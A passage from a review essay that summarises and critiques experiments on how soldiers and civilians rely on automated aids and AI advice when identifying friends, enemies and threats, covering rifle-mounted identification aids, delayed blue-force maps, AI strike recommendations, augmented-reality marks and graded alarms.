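To separate reliance on the aid from skill at recognising targets, these researchers calculated how ready to shoot a participant should be, given the share of enemies among the targets and the points at stake for each kind of error. They compared this with the participant's actual readiness, which they estimated from how often he or she shot at enemies and at friends. On the range in the earlier example, "unknown" from a 60% aid should lower the evidence a soldier needs before shooting from 5:1 to 2:1. A soldier who lowers it further relies on the aid too much, and one who still demands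 5:1 relies on it too little.

Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust in the aid and their use of it became more appropriate. Bryant's summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so it supports telling users how reliable an aid is but doesn't show how many mistaken shots this would prevent.

Participants' stated trust in the aid only partly matched their use of it. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but belief in its reliability was not closely related to reliance. Bryant suggests that trust links belief to reliance, although correlations cannot establish that.

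In a second experiment, researchers changed how participants activated the aid and how it presented its answer, to see whether differences between simulated aids and real prototypes mattered. These changes affected how much participants trusted the answer but generally not how much they relied on it. A unit that wants to know whether its soldiers misuse an aid therefore needs to record what they do with it, because their answers to a questionnaire about trust could change with the look of the device even if their shooting did not.

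In a third experiment, participants saw the aid's reliability on a display during the task. A symbol that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell helped them distinguish friends from enemies. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display element showed both its answer and its reliability than when the two were separate. A figure learned in a briefing is easy to forget during a firefight, so how soldiers are shown the reliability could matter as much as whether they are told it. Such a display would work only if the device could determine its current reliability, which depends partly on how many nearby allies lack transponders, and a rifle cannot count them.

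### When friends appear on a map ten seconds late

Bryant and Smith compared a rifle-mounted aid, whose light turned blue when the target was a friend, with a hand-held map that showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot (blue-force tracking). The 24 participants were staff of a Canadian defence laboratory, students and other volunteers from universities. They played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified computer game and shot with a mouse. Figures came into view one at a time, and participants could recognise enemies by their weapon, uniform and walk, and by whether they were aiming a rifle.

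Both aids worked perfectly in the first experiment. Participants shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends with either aid than without one, and the two aids did not differ significantly on either measure.

Every figure in the experiment was a friend or an enemy, so when the rifle aid's light stayed dark, the figure was always an enemy. Participants could do very well by treating a dark light as "enemy", a habit that would endanger civilians and allies on a real street. The soldiers on Kogler's range could rely on the same rule when they used the perfect aid. Neither result shows that people handle "unknown" well when it is ambiguous.

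The second experiment, with another 24 people, used only the map. It showed current positions in the first and last rounds and positions ten seconds old in the two rounds between. Bryant and Smith kept the delay secret in the second round and told participants about it before the third. (They discarded one person's results because of poor performance.)

Participants shot at more than 90% of enemies in every round, but they shot at many more friends when the map was late. In ten seconds, a friend walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres, so he can appear in front of the shooter while the map still shows him behind a building. A shooter who sees a figure where the map shows no dot may conclude that the figure is an enemy. This is the same mistake as treating "unknown", which indicates a missing reply, as "enemy".

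Warning participants about the delay made no detectable difference. They had a strong tendency to shoot in both delayed rounds. The printed formula for this tendency gives the opposite sign from Bryant and Smith's description of it, but the larger number of friends shot confirms the direction. The warning's effect is harder to judge because the warning always came after a round in which participants had used the delayed map without knowing it was delayed. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the errors, since performance recovered when the map returned to real time.

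This seems to conflict with the benefit of disclosure in Wang, Jamieson and Hollands' work. A likely reason is that a map's delay is harder to act on than an error rate. Someone who learns that a third of "unknown" answers come from friends can simply be slower to shoot after each one, but using the fact that the map is ten seconds old means working out where each friend has gone since, while already aiming at someone. A more useful warning would state what to do, for example never to treat a missing dot as a reason to shoot.

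A ten-second delay was also short for the technology of the time. Bryant and Smith chose it partly because military exercises had treated it as a target for timely updates, and they noted that existing systems typically lagged by several minutes. A map that old could still show a headquarters roughly where its units were, but it would be dangerous for a soldier to rely on it to identify someone at the end of the street.

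### Detectors that find one side more easily

Later Canadian experiments replaced the transponder with an imagined computer-vision system that draws boxes around people. Such a system can mark people who carry no equipment, but it may detect some kinds of people more easily than others. It was a forerunner of the augmented-reality cues that the US Army has since tested.

Suppose a detector draws a box around 90% of enemies and 60% of friends. A box is then only 1.5 times as likely on an enemy as on a friend. A missing box is more informative, because the detector leaves 40% of friends unmarked but only 10% of enemies. When a soldier sees an unmarked figure, the odds that it is a friend are therefore four times what they would otherwise be. If the detector marks friends more often than enemies, a missing box makes an enemy more likely instead. Soldiers who don't know which group their detector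 marks more often can't tell what a missing box implies.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes an experiment in which 28 soldiers had to find and identify human targets on a virtual battlefield, by day and by night, with and without an automatic target detector. The researchers set the detector to favour enemies, friends or neither. Soldiers found more targets with the detector than without it.

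Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told the technology news site Motherboard that participants who knew which way the detector erred were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Detection was much better with the detector, whichever way it erred. The article's conclusion that the aid helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it, goes further than Hollands' statement. Participants clearly used the information, but following the bias improves identification only if they do so by the right amount. With the 90% and 60% detector, a soldier who treated every box as an enemy would shoot far too many friends.

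Hollands' colleague Greg Jamieson argued in the same article that such an aid need not be perfect, or even as good as a soldier, as long as a person pulls the trigger and understands the system's limits. He suggested that designers work on communicating reliability instead of trying to eliminate every error. The detection results support him, since even a biased detector helped soldiers notice people they would have missed. Bryant and Smith's experiment with a late map is the best evidence against relying on communication alone, because participants knew about the fault and still shot more friends.

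### Expecting an enemy

Another experiment in Bryant's project shows how a warning can affect identification without a device. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin had 28 Canadian reservists patrol a simulated village and decide whether each soldier they met was friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some rounds, the reservists read that there was a general threat in the area.

With the warning, participants reported more hostile soldiers but were not significantly better at recognising the real ones. They also misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, although this effect was marginal. A vague threat report could therefore make a soldier more likely to treat an "unknown" as an enemy. That would be justified if enemies really were more likely when such a report arrived, but a message such as the patrol's "possible gunman in ambush" may be based only on a warm shape.

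The reservists faced the most realistic mix of people in these studies, since some were neutral. Two-thirds of Kogler's targets were enemies, as were about half of the figures at Bryant and Smith's checkpoint. On most patrols nearly everyone in view is a civilian or a friend, so shooting when in doubt would kill many more of them for each enemy stopped than it would at those proportions.

The Canadian project had planned to test its ideas in a field exercise, and Bryant considered one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008. The exercise did not let him directly measure the decisions he wanted to study. The forward air controllers, who were central to identifying targets, were helping to run it and contributed no data. Organisers of such exercises have their own training goals and are reluctant to change their plans for an experiment, so the team dropped the field test.

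## Experiments with military personnel using AI advice

Few experiments have tested whether military personnel defer to AI advice, and most of those do not support the assumption, often made by legal and ethical writers on military AI, that officers will approve whatever target the software names. Military participants followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians in one experiment, trusted a machine less than a human analyst in another, and ignored the AI's advice in a third. But participants in these experiments mostly had to name a target or decide whether to approve an attack, one case at a time, and none faced a long run of mostly irrelevant alerts.

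### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), the largest experiment, surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

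A "team member" then gave a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and was described as either extensively tested and trained for this task or still being tested and trained. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so they could compare good and bad advice in otherwise similar rounds. But this meant the friend-or-enemy recommendations were right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and the "extensively tested" aid was no more accurate than the other one. Participants would have done best to ignore both, but they were given no indication of this. The experiment therefore shows how readily people change their minds for a plausible adviser, but not whether they would adjust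 to an adviser's real accuracy.

People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. They also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of it changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. These rates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate does not by itself indicate automation bias.

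### How often cadets followed wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

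| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same error, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

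The second and third rows describe the same error. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high as the raw rates, mainly because the model leaves out rounds with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. It still includes rounds where the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets gave up a correct answer on the AI's advice about 11% of the time, and the public about 35%. These estimates are rough because the real rounds had a time limit.

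The counts in the last row do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The advice must have been correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or some 258, and the researchers count 229 of these as rejections. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of these rounds, although they had got 77% right during practice. The 229 must therefore include many rounds in which a cadet was right from the start, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. The same is true of the public's 718. How often people who were wrong refused a correct suggestion remains unknown, so the 45% is not evidence of widespread algorithm aversion.

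Good judgement could explain part of the gap in wrong answers, because following an adviser makes sense only when it is right more often than the person it advises. Members of the public scored 52% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so they had reason to follow almost any adviser they thought competent. Cadets scored 77%, so they had reason to follow only an adviser that was right more often than that. But the gap remained after the statistical model accounted for scores in the five practice rounds, so skill as measured by those scores does not explain it.

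The experiment tests only commission errors. Participants who got no advice had no chance to change their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors.

### Whether AI training made the difference

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as a success for training. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they scored about twice as high as the public on a short test of AI knowledge. They were also more sceptical, as more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the opposite was true of the public.

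But the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, in having been selected by the military, and in having volunteered through a course that gave them a small bonus for taking part. In Kahn and colleagues' model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. They write that they cannot prove training was the cause.

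The comparison is also weakened by timing, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that it is still fair because identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI. But many cadets had three more years to use chatbots and notice their mistakes, which could teach anyone to double-check a machine.

The best sign that training had an effect is how cadets responded to the description of the adviser. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). A table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both cadets and the public, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. Paying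 attention to testing is a good habit, but it misled the cadets here because the well-tested adviser was no better. It could also mislead a soldier who is on patrol in a village with a target detector that passed its tests in a desert.

The nine-country results suggest that a little training might do harm, since people with a moderate AI background switched most. But that pattern comes from comparing different people, and taking a course may not change a person's behavior in the same way. An army could test this by randomly assigning half of a group of soldiers to a course and then giving all of them the same task. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the result should not be applied to an ordinary infantry platoon.

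### Approving a strike on a machine's recommendation

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military has used for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic comparison, in which participants judge intelligence about a target and the researchers vary whether it comes from an AI or human analysts.

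*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was larger when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Neither summary gives the size of the differences.

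It is less clear that this is aversion in the strict sense, because an officer who approves fewer strikes recommended by a machine may be right to do so if the machine is less accurate or its reasons are harder to check. The comparison also can't completely rule out automation bias. Officers could trust both the machine and human analysts too much, but trust the analysts more.

A small, constant difference in trust between human analysts and the machine could explain the larger difference at high civilian harm. Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right about 80% of targets and the software about 70%. For a strike that needs a 50% chance of being right, the officer approves both. If the risk to civilians raises the requirement to 75%, the officer approves only the analysts' target.

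The effect of more detailed information is encouraging if it helps officers find mistakes. According to the abstract, the system's explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. But a rise in approvals is good only if the extra strikes are on the right targets, and an explanation can also persuade people to approve a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, and the best remedies got people to verify the output independently. A patrol leader gains more from seeing that a "possible gunman" alert is based on a single warm shape than from reading a fluent paragraph about why the alert is probably right.

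Other experiments found little difference between human and machine advisers. West Point cadets changed their answers at a rate of 6.5% with the AI and 6.1% with the human. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

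The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Cadets advised by a robot often wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet they changed their choices as often as the others. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these shifts are not automation bias. Some cadets may also have changed their choice just because the researchers asked again. The experiment can't rule this out because every cadet received advice.

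Only the Israeli experiments, therefore, clearly show distrust of machines in particular. This may be because they used a realistic system and asked participants to approve a strike. Wide press coverage of the use of targeting software in Gaza may also have given Israeli personnel stronger opinions about such software than American cadets had about an aircraft quiz.

### When people can look for themselves

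In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels change decisions to shoot. They asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated remote weapon that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past. The person carried a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. Trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

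Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect boxes and labels like those of real recognition software. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but they do not point consistently in either direction.

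What the person carried mattered much more. If the published model is a standard logistic one, trainees decided correctly in about 93% of the sharper clips with a rifle but only about 29% of those with a camera, which would mean they shot most of the people holding cameras. In the other series they were right around 95% of the time, so labels could have prevented few mistakes there. Correct labels could have prevented the most mistakes in the camera clips, but they seem to have prevented few or none.

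The trainees had some reason to ignore the labels, since the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and wrong labels were as common as correct ones across the full set of clips. Dobos and colleagues suggest the warning may have led some trainees to disregard the labels altogether. The warning might have worked better if it had included an error rate or listed the objects the software tends to confuse. The Canadian experiments with rifle-mounted aids support this, since participants used those aids more appropriately once they knew how reliable the aids were.

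*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite with civilian participants, who imagined that they were flying an armed drone. They saw eight images one after another, each for 0.65 seconds, with a symbol that marked the place as containing enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

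| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. A lifelike robot in the same room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. When a humanlike robot disagreed with participants' answers in the online experiment, they reversed 68% of them. The figure was 65% for a simple machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. A tablet's plain appearance would probably not reduce its influence much.

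When the robot randomly agreed with participants, their confidence in their answer rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A patrol leader who wrongly guesses that a gunman is behind a wall could similarly become more confident if the software happens to agree.

Holbrook and colleagues call the reversals overtrust, and the trust was certainly unwarranted. Still, participants were unsure of their own memory, received no feedback, and in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their answers made sense given that belief, but they were mistaken to believe in the machine's ability without evidence.

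The best explanation for these different results is that people follow a machine more when they can't check its answer. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. This is an inference from separate experiments that also differed in participants' age, training and task, but it fits the laboratory finding that people respond differently to alarms they can check.

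The patrol could therefore easily trust its trace alarm too much, because nobody can see the residue. If the drone picture of the courtyard is clear, the leader would probably trust it over the label, and would be right to if it shows a farmer with a spade. But if the picture shows only a pale blur, the leader is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

### What officers say and what pilots do

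Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied which features make senior officers trust military AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment. In this method, respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher isolate the effect of each feature. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* describes nine features, which cover how a system is used, its results and its oversight.

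Officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The findings show that officers have clear conditions for trusting AI, but not whether they would insist on those conditions with a recommendation on the screen and a few minutes to decide.

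In a US Army experiment reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, handled four simulated flight tasks at once. They could hand any task to an automatic system, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on that task dropped too low. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it.

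Workload predicted whether aviators followed the prompts. Their workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted a prompt and 16 when they did not. Whether the system was 70% or 90% accurate made no detectable difference. Each trial lasted about five minutes, which may have been too short for aviators to notice how accurate the system was, and 17 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

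Ranes and colleagues call this compliance, but it differs from believing a threat alert. The aviators accepted help with a task they were already struggling with, and using the automation did improve their scores. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students with an extra task checked fewer alarms. Together, these findings suggest that busy people choose whatever option demands the least attention. The aviators let the machine fly, while a patrol leader with a rifleman to watch may swipe the alert away.

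### Are fears of automation bias overstated?

Shereshevsky argues that the legal and ethical literature has assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it, and that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The military experiments partly support this. Cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence, and the Australian trainees behaved as if the labels weren't there. If armies guard only against blind trust, they may train soldiers to dismiss correct warnings as well.

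One reply is that participants had an easier job than real officers. They made about a dozen decisions, knew that researchers were watching, and had no other targets waiting. They also often received wrong advice, which is likely to keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

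The before-and-after design could also understate a machine's influence, because Kahn and colleagues' participants and Holbrook's all formed their own view before receiving any advice. When software nominates targets, the officer sees its suggestion first and may never form an independent view. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes how AI can determine which options reach a commander at all. A commander may then examine each proposed building carefully and never learn of the one that the software left out. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort human oversight.

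Even a low error rate can do great harm at scale. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI that produces 50 a day. If one in ten of the AI's targets were wrong and officers approved 8.3% of the wrong ones, the cadets' adjusted rate, about 150 wrong targets would get through each year. Shereshevsky's own concern about scale is that an army could attack far more lawful targets and cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

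Institutions can also cause these errors even when the individual is not biased. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeys such a procedure makes a commission error, and so would a better-trained officer under the same orders.

The experiments show that military personnel do not inevitably approve whatever a machine recommends, but there is far too little evidence to conclude that automation bias is a minor risk in war. The low rates of automation bias come from people who could check the answer and had only one task. An army that wants similar rates in the field would have to give its officers the same conditions.

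### From single decisions to a stream of alerts

The experiments provide little evidence about how soldiers respond after dozens of alerts that call for no action. Each person made only 10 or 12 decisions and got hardly any feedback, so a cry-wolf effect had no chance to develop. Only the aviators had several tasks to do at once, and their machine offered help instead of warning of a threat.

The experiments also leave out protective action. Holbrook's participants were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, so they were more reluctant to switch towards killing than away from it. The same reluctance may explain the Israeli personnel's caution about strikes with high civilian harm. Taking cover kills nobody, so the same people might do it in response to a machine's alert even if they would never fire on a machine's advice.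 Aversion to AI strike recommendations is therefore no reason to expect soldiers to ignore a drone detector.

Some lessons probably do carry over. Holbrook and colleagues propose that people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, the same order that helped in the luggage-screening experiments. They also suggest showing the advice only on request. That could work for an alert about the warm shape in the courtyard, but a drone warning has to interrupt the soldier.

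An experiment closer to the patrol's situation would put soldiers through hours of simulated patrolling, with a realistic share of false alerts and a few threats that set off no alert. Those missed threats would be the hardest part to include. With the cargo scanner's figures, researchers would have to send about 9,500 vehicles that set off no alert past one soldier to create ten chances for an omission error. If they used fewer vehicles and more hidden bombs, the soldier would soon learn not to trust the absence of an alert.

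## Experiments on how alerts are shown

A designer can show the same sensor reading as a box around a figure, a coloured light, a percentage or a line at the bottom of a list. The choice can change how many threats people find and how often they mistake something harmless for a threat, even though it doesn't make the sensor more accurate. In experiments, some displays that look helpful made decisions worse, and the people using them didn't always notice.

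### False, missing and misplaced marks

Augmented reality draws digital marks over what a person sees, such as an icon above each suspected vehicle. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared two faults in such marks. The 140 participants, who were students and paid online workers, not soldiers, searched still pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank they found. The system left some tanks unmarked for one group, while for the other it marked every tank but also put tank icons over some houses. The system's reliability varied from 25% to 100%, and everyone also searched nine pictures without marks.

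People searched for longer when the system missed a lot of tanks, so missing marks never made them overlook more tanks than they did without help. But even a fairly small share of false marks made people overlook more tanks than they did with no marks, although every tank in those pictures had an icon above it. The group with false marks was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank.

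As false icons became more common, people spent less time on each picture and accepted more of the false ones. The cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people distrust alerts, would have made them accept fewer. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter led people to stop checking carefully. Soldiers in combat would be more motivated to check carefully, but they may have to do it for hours.

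Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design. At 25% reliability, the group with missing marks had 36 tanks to find, while the group with false marks had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. People tend to overlook rare targets, so the scarcity of tanks could have added to the misses. The result is still cause for concern because a battlefield also combines rare threats with many false marks, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the marks themselves.

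Trust in the system was about the same in both groups, although one performed much worse. Soldiers who say they like a display may therefore be missing threats because of it. Monfort and colleagues also argue for limits on how far soldiers can raise a detector's sensitivity. A soldier afraid of missing a gunman has good reason to turn it up, but could then get so many false marks that the gunman is harder to find.

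The harm was greatest for distant tanks, where people couldn't easily check an icon against what they saw. Monfort and colleagues suggest that designers who can't make distant marks reliable should mark only nearby targets. But Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) found in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues in Simulated Sparse and Dense Scenes* that a correct mark is also most useful at a distance. They had 29 US soldiers search a simulated thermal image of a wide arc of people for the one holding a rifle. The mark was exact, 1, 3 or 5 degrees off, or absent. The table gives the results at the farthest of three ranges.

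| Mark | Found the armed person within 60 seconds | Extra search time compared with an exact mark |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99% | none |
| 1 degree off | 99% | 3 seconds |
| 3 degrees off | 95% | 8 seconds |
| 5 degrees off | 95% | 8 seconds |
| No mark | 71% | 21 seconds |

Even a badly placed mark was much better than none. Without a mark, soldiers found 93% of distant targets when people stood 20 metres apart, but only 39% when people stood half a metre apart. At the closest range, an error of 5 degrees added less than half a second.

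At a distance of 100 metres, a mark that is 5 degrees off is about 9 metres from the armed person. The zoomed view in the experiment was only 2.7 degrees wide, so a soldier who zoomed in on the mark would not see that person. In a crowded street, the mark would probably be above somebody else.

The experiment by Graybeal and colleagues can't show how often an imprecise mark would lead a soldier to shoot the wrong person. They counted a choice as correct if it was within 1.35 degrees of the armed person, so in a dense crowd a soldier could choose a neighbour and still be counted as correct. Every scene also contained exactly one armed person, and the only mark always referred to that person, so the soldiers never had to consider that nobody was armed. The results support using an imprecise mark to decide where to look, but a soldier would still need to see the weapon before shooting.

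### Bold boxes and soft highlights

A bright box draws attention to its contents, and possibly away from everything else. Doctors who read scans with computer-drawn marks sometimes stop searching too early and miss what the computer left unmarked, especially when disease is rare. A softer highlight might avoid this, and has worked well in searches of still images.

In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) had 40 US soldiers guard a checkpoint in virtual reality while a uniformed figure walked towards them among civilians. The soldiers had to decide from the figure's camouflage pattern whether to shoot him or let him pass, and also report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The figure had a yellow box around him, a soft yellow glow or no mark. In the two conditions with marks, the system also wrongly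 marked three or four of the roughly ten civilians in view.

The marks did not clearly change how often soldiers mistook a friend for an enemy or an enemy for a friend, or how quickly they first looked at the figure. Soldiers reported about 88% of the civilians in the windows, and neither kind of mark lowered this share overall. They let the figure come slightly closer before deciding when it was marked with the box (25 metres) than when it had no mark (about 28 metres).

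Soldiers found the glow more frustrating than no mark, with a frustration score of 45 compared with 36, and those who were more frustrated also made more identification errors. Several soldiers reported eye discomfort. The researchers had drawn the glow with a grainy texture to imitate the limits of current headsets, and it may have flickered as the figure moved, so a smoother glow might do better.

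The marks had little chance to make a difference in this experiment, because the figure always came from one of four places, which soldiers quickly learned to watch, and a civilian appeared in a window in 80% of trials. A real sentry may watch empty windows all day. There was also a hint that attention narrowed with the soft glow, which was meant to prevent this. Soldiers with the glow reported 81% of civilians who appeared while the soldier was looking at the figure, compared with 90% of civilians whose appearance didn't depend on where the soldier was looking. The results don't show that bold boxes are safe in a long watch with few threats, but they give no reason to expect softer boxes to solve the problem.

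### Showing a threat estimate with its uncertainty

The marks in that experiment drew attention to a figure without indicating whether he was an enemy. In a 2024 follow-up, Gardony and colleagues added a display above the box that showed the estimated chance that he was. One version was a bar that filled as the chance rose, and the other was a row of ten dots. Both changed ten times a second. The level jumped about when the software was unsure and settled as the figure came closer and the estimate improved. This was meant to be easier to understand than a statistical range.

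Among 29 soldiers, neither version improved overall accuracy. When the figure wore a clear pattern and started nearby, soldiers mostly relied on what they could see themselves. They were cautious about answering "enemy", and with the plain box only about 10% of those answers were wrong.

The estimate seems to have weakened this caution when the figure started farther away. About 18% of "enemy" answers about distant figures in clear patterns were wrong with the plain box, compared with about 33% with the ten dots and a similar share with the bar. Each of these mistakes would mean shooting a friend. The percentages are imprecise (6–34% for the box and 20–47% for the dots), so the true increase could be small.

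A likely reason is that many soldiers decided before the software's estimate had settled. The estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away, which was also when soldiers most wanted help. They were earning points for their performance and answered after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the earlier experiment. The display didn't show that the estimate would improve if they waited.

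A label such as "gunman, 60%" on a blurred warm shape could therefore be worse for the patrol leader than no label, because the leader has little other information and the number may depend on the same blurred image. A more useful display would show what would improve the estimate, such as "shape unclear, drone closer in 20 seconds". Gardony and colleagues didn't test such a message.

### How a graded alarm helps a busy operator

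A graded alarm gives a few levels of warning instead of a precise estimate. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one on people who had to keep a marker on target while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. The alarm indicated how likely a signal was. They found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that showing the likelihood of a signal could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their burden. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that the study had only four participants.

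Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues also used. Participants did sums while an alarm system judged containers. Some got only red alarms, 43% of which were real. For others, the system split the same alerts into red alarms, 88% of which were real, and amber warnings, 29% of which were real.

When participants could check a container, those with the plain alarm checked 92% of alerts and followed 1% without checking. Those with the graded alarm checked 92% of the amber warnings but followed 63% of the red alarms without checking. The graded-alarm group made about nine fewer checks per 100 containers, completed more sums and made no more mistakes than the plain-alarm group. The grades helped because participants could tell which alerts were worth the time to check.

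Participants also trusted the graded system more, although both systems gave the same number of alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people see a false alarm as a machine error, but a warning that something might be wrong can turn out to be unfounded without seeming like one.

### How grading leads people to dismiss real threats

When Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had no way to check the alerts, they answered 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the amber warnings. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the weaker alerts. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes a later experiment with 44 students that shows how many real problems can go unanswered as a result. It compared three systems, which had one, two or three grades of alert. Of every 100 containers, 30 were bad, and each system gave 68 alerts, about 29 of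 them real.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported response rates, on the assumption that people who answered only some of the alerts in a grade could not tell which were real. That was true in this experiment.

| System | Alerts answered | False alerts answered | Real alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alarm | 38 of 68 | about 22 | about 13 |
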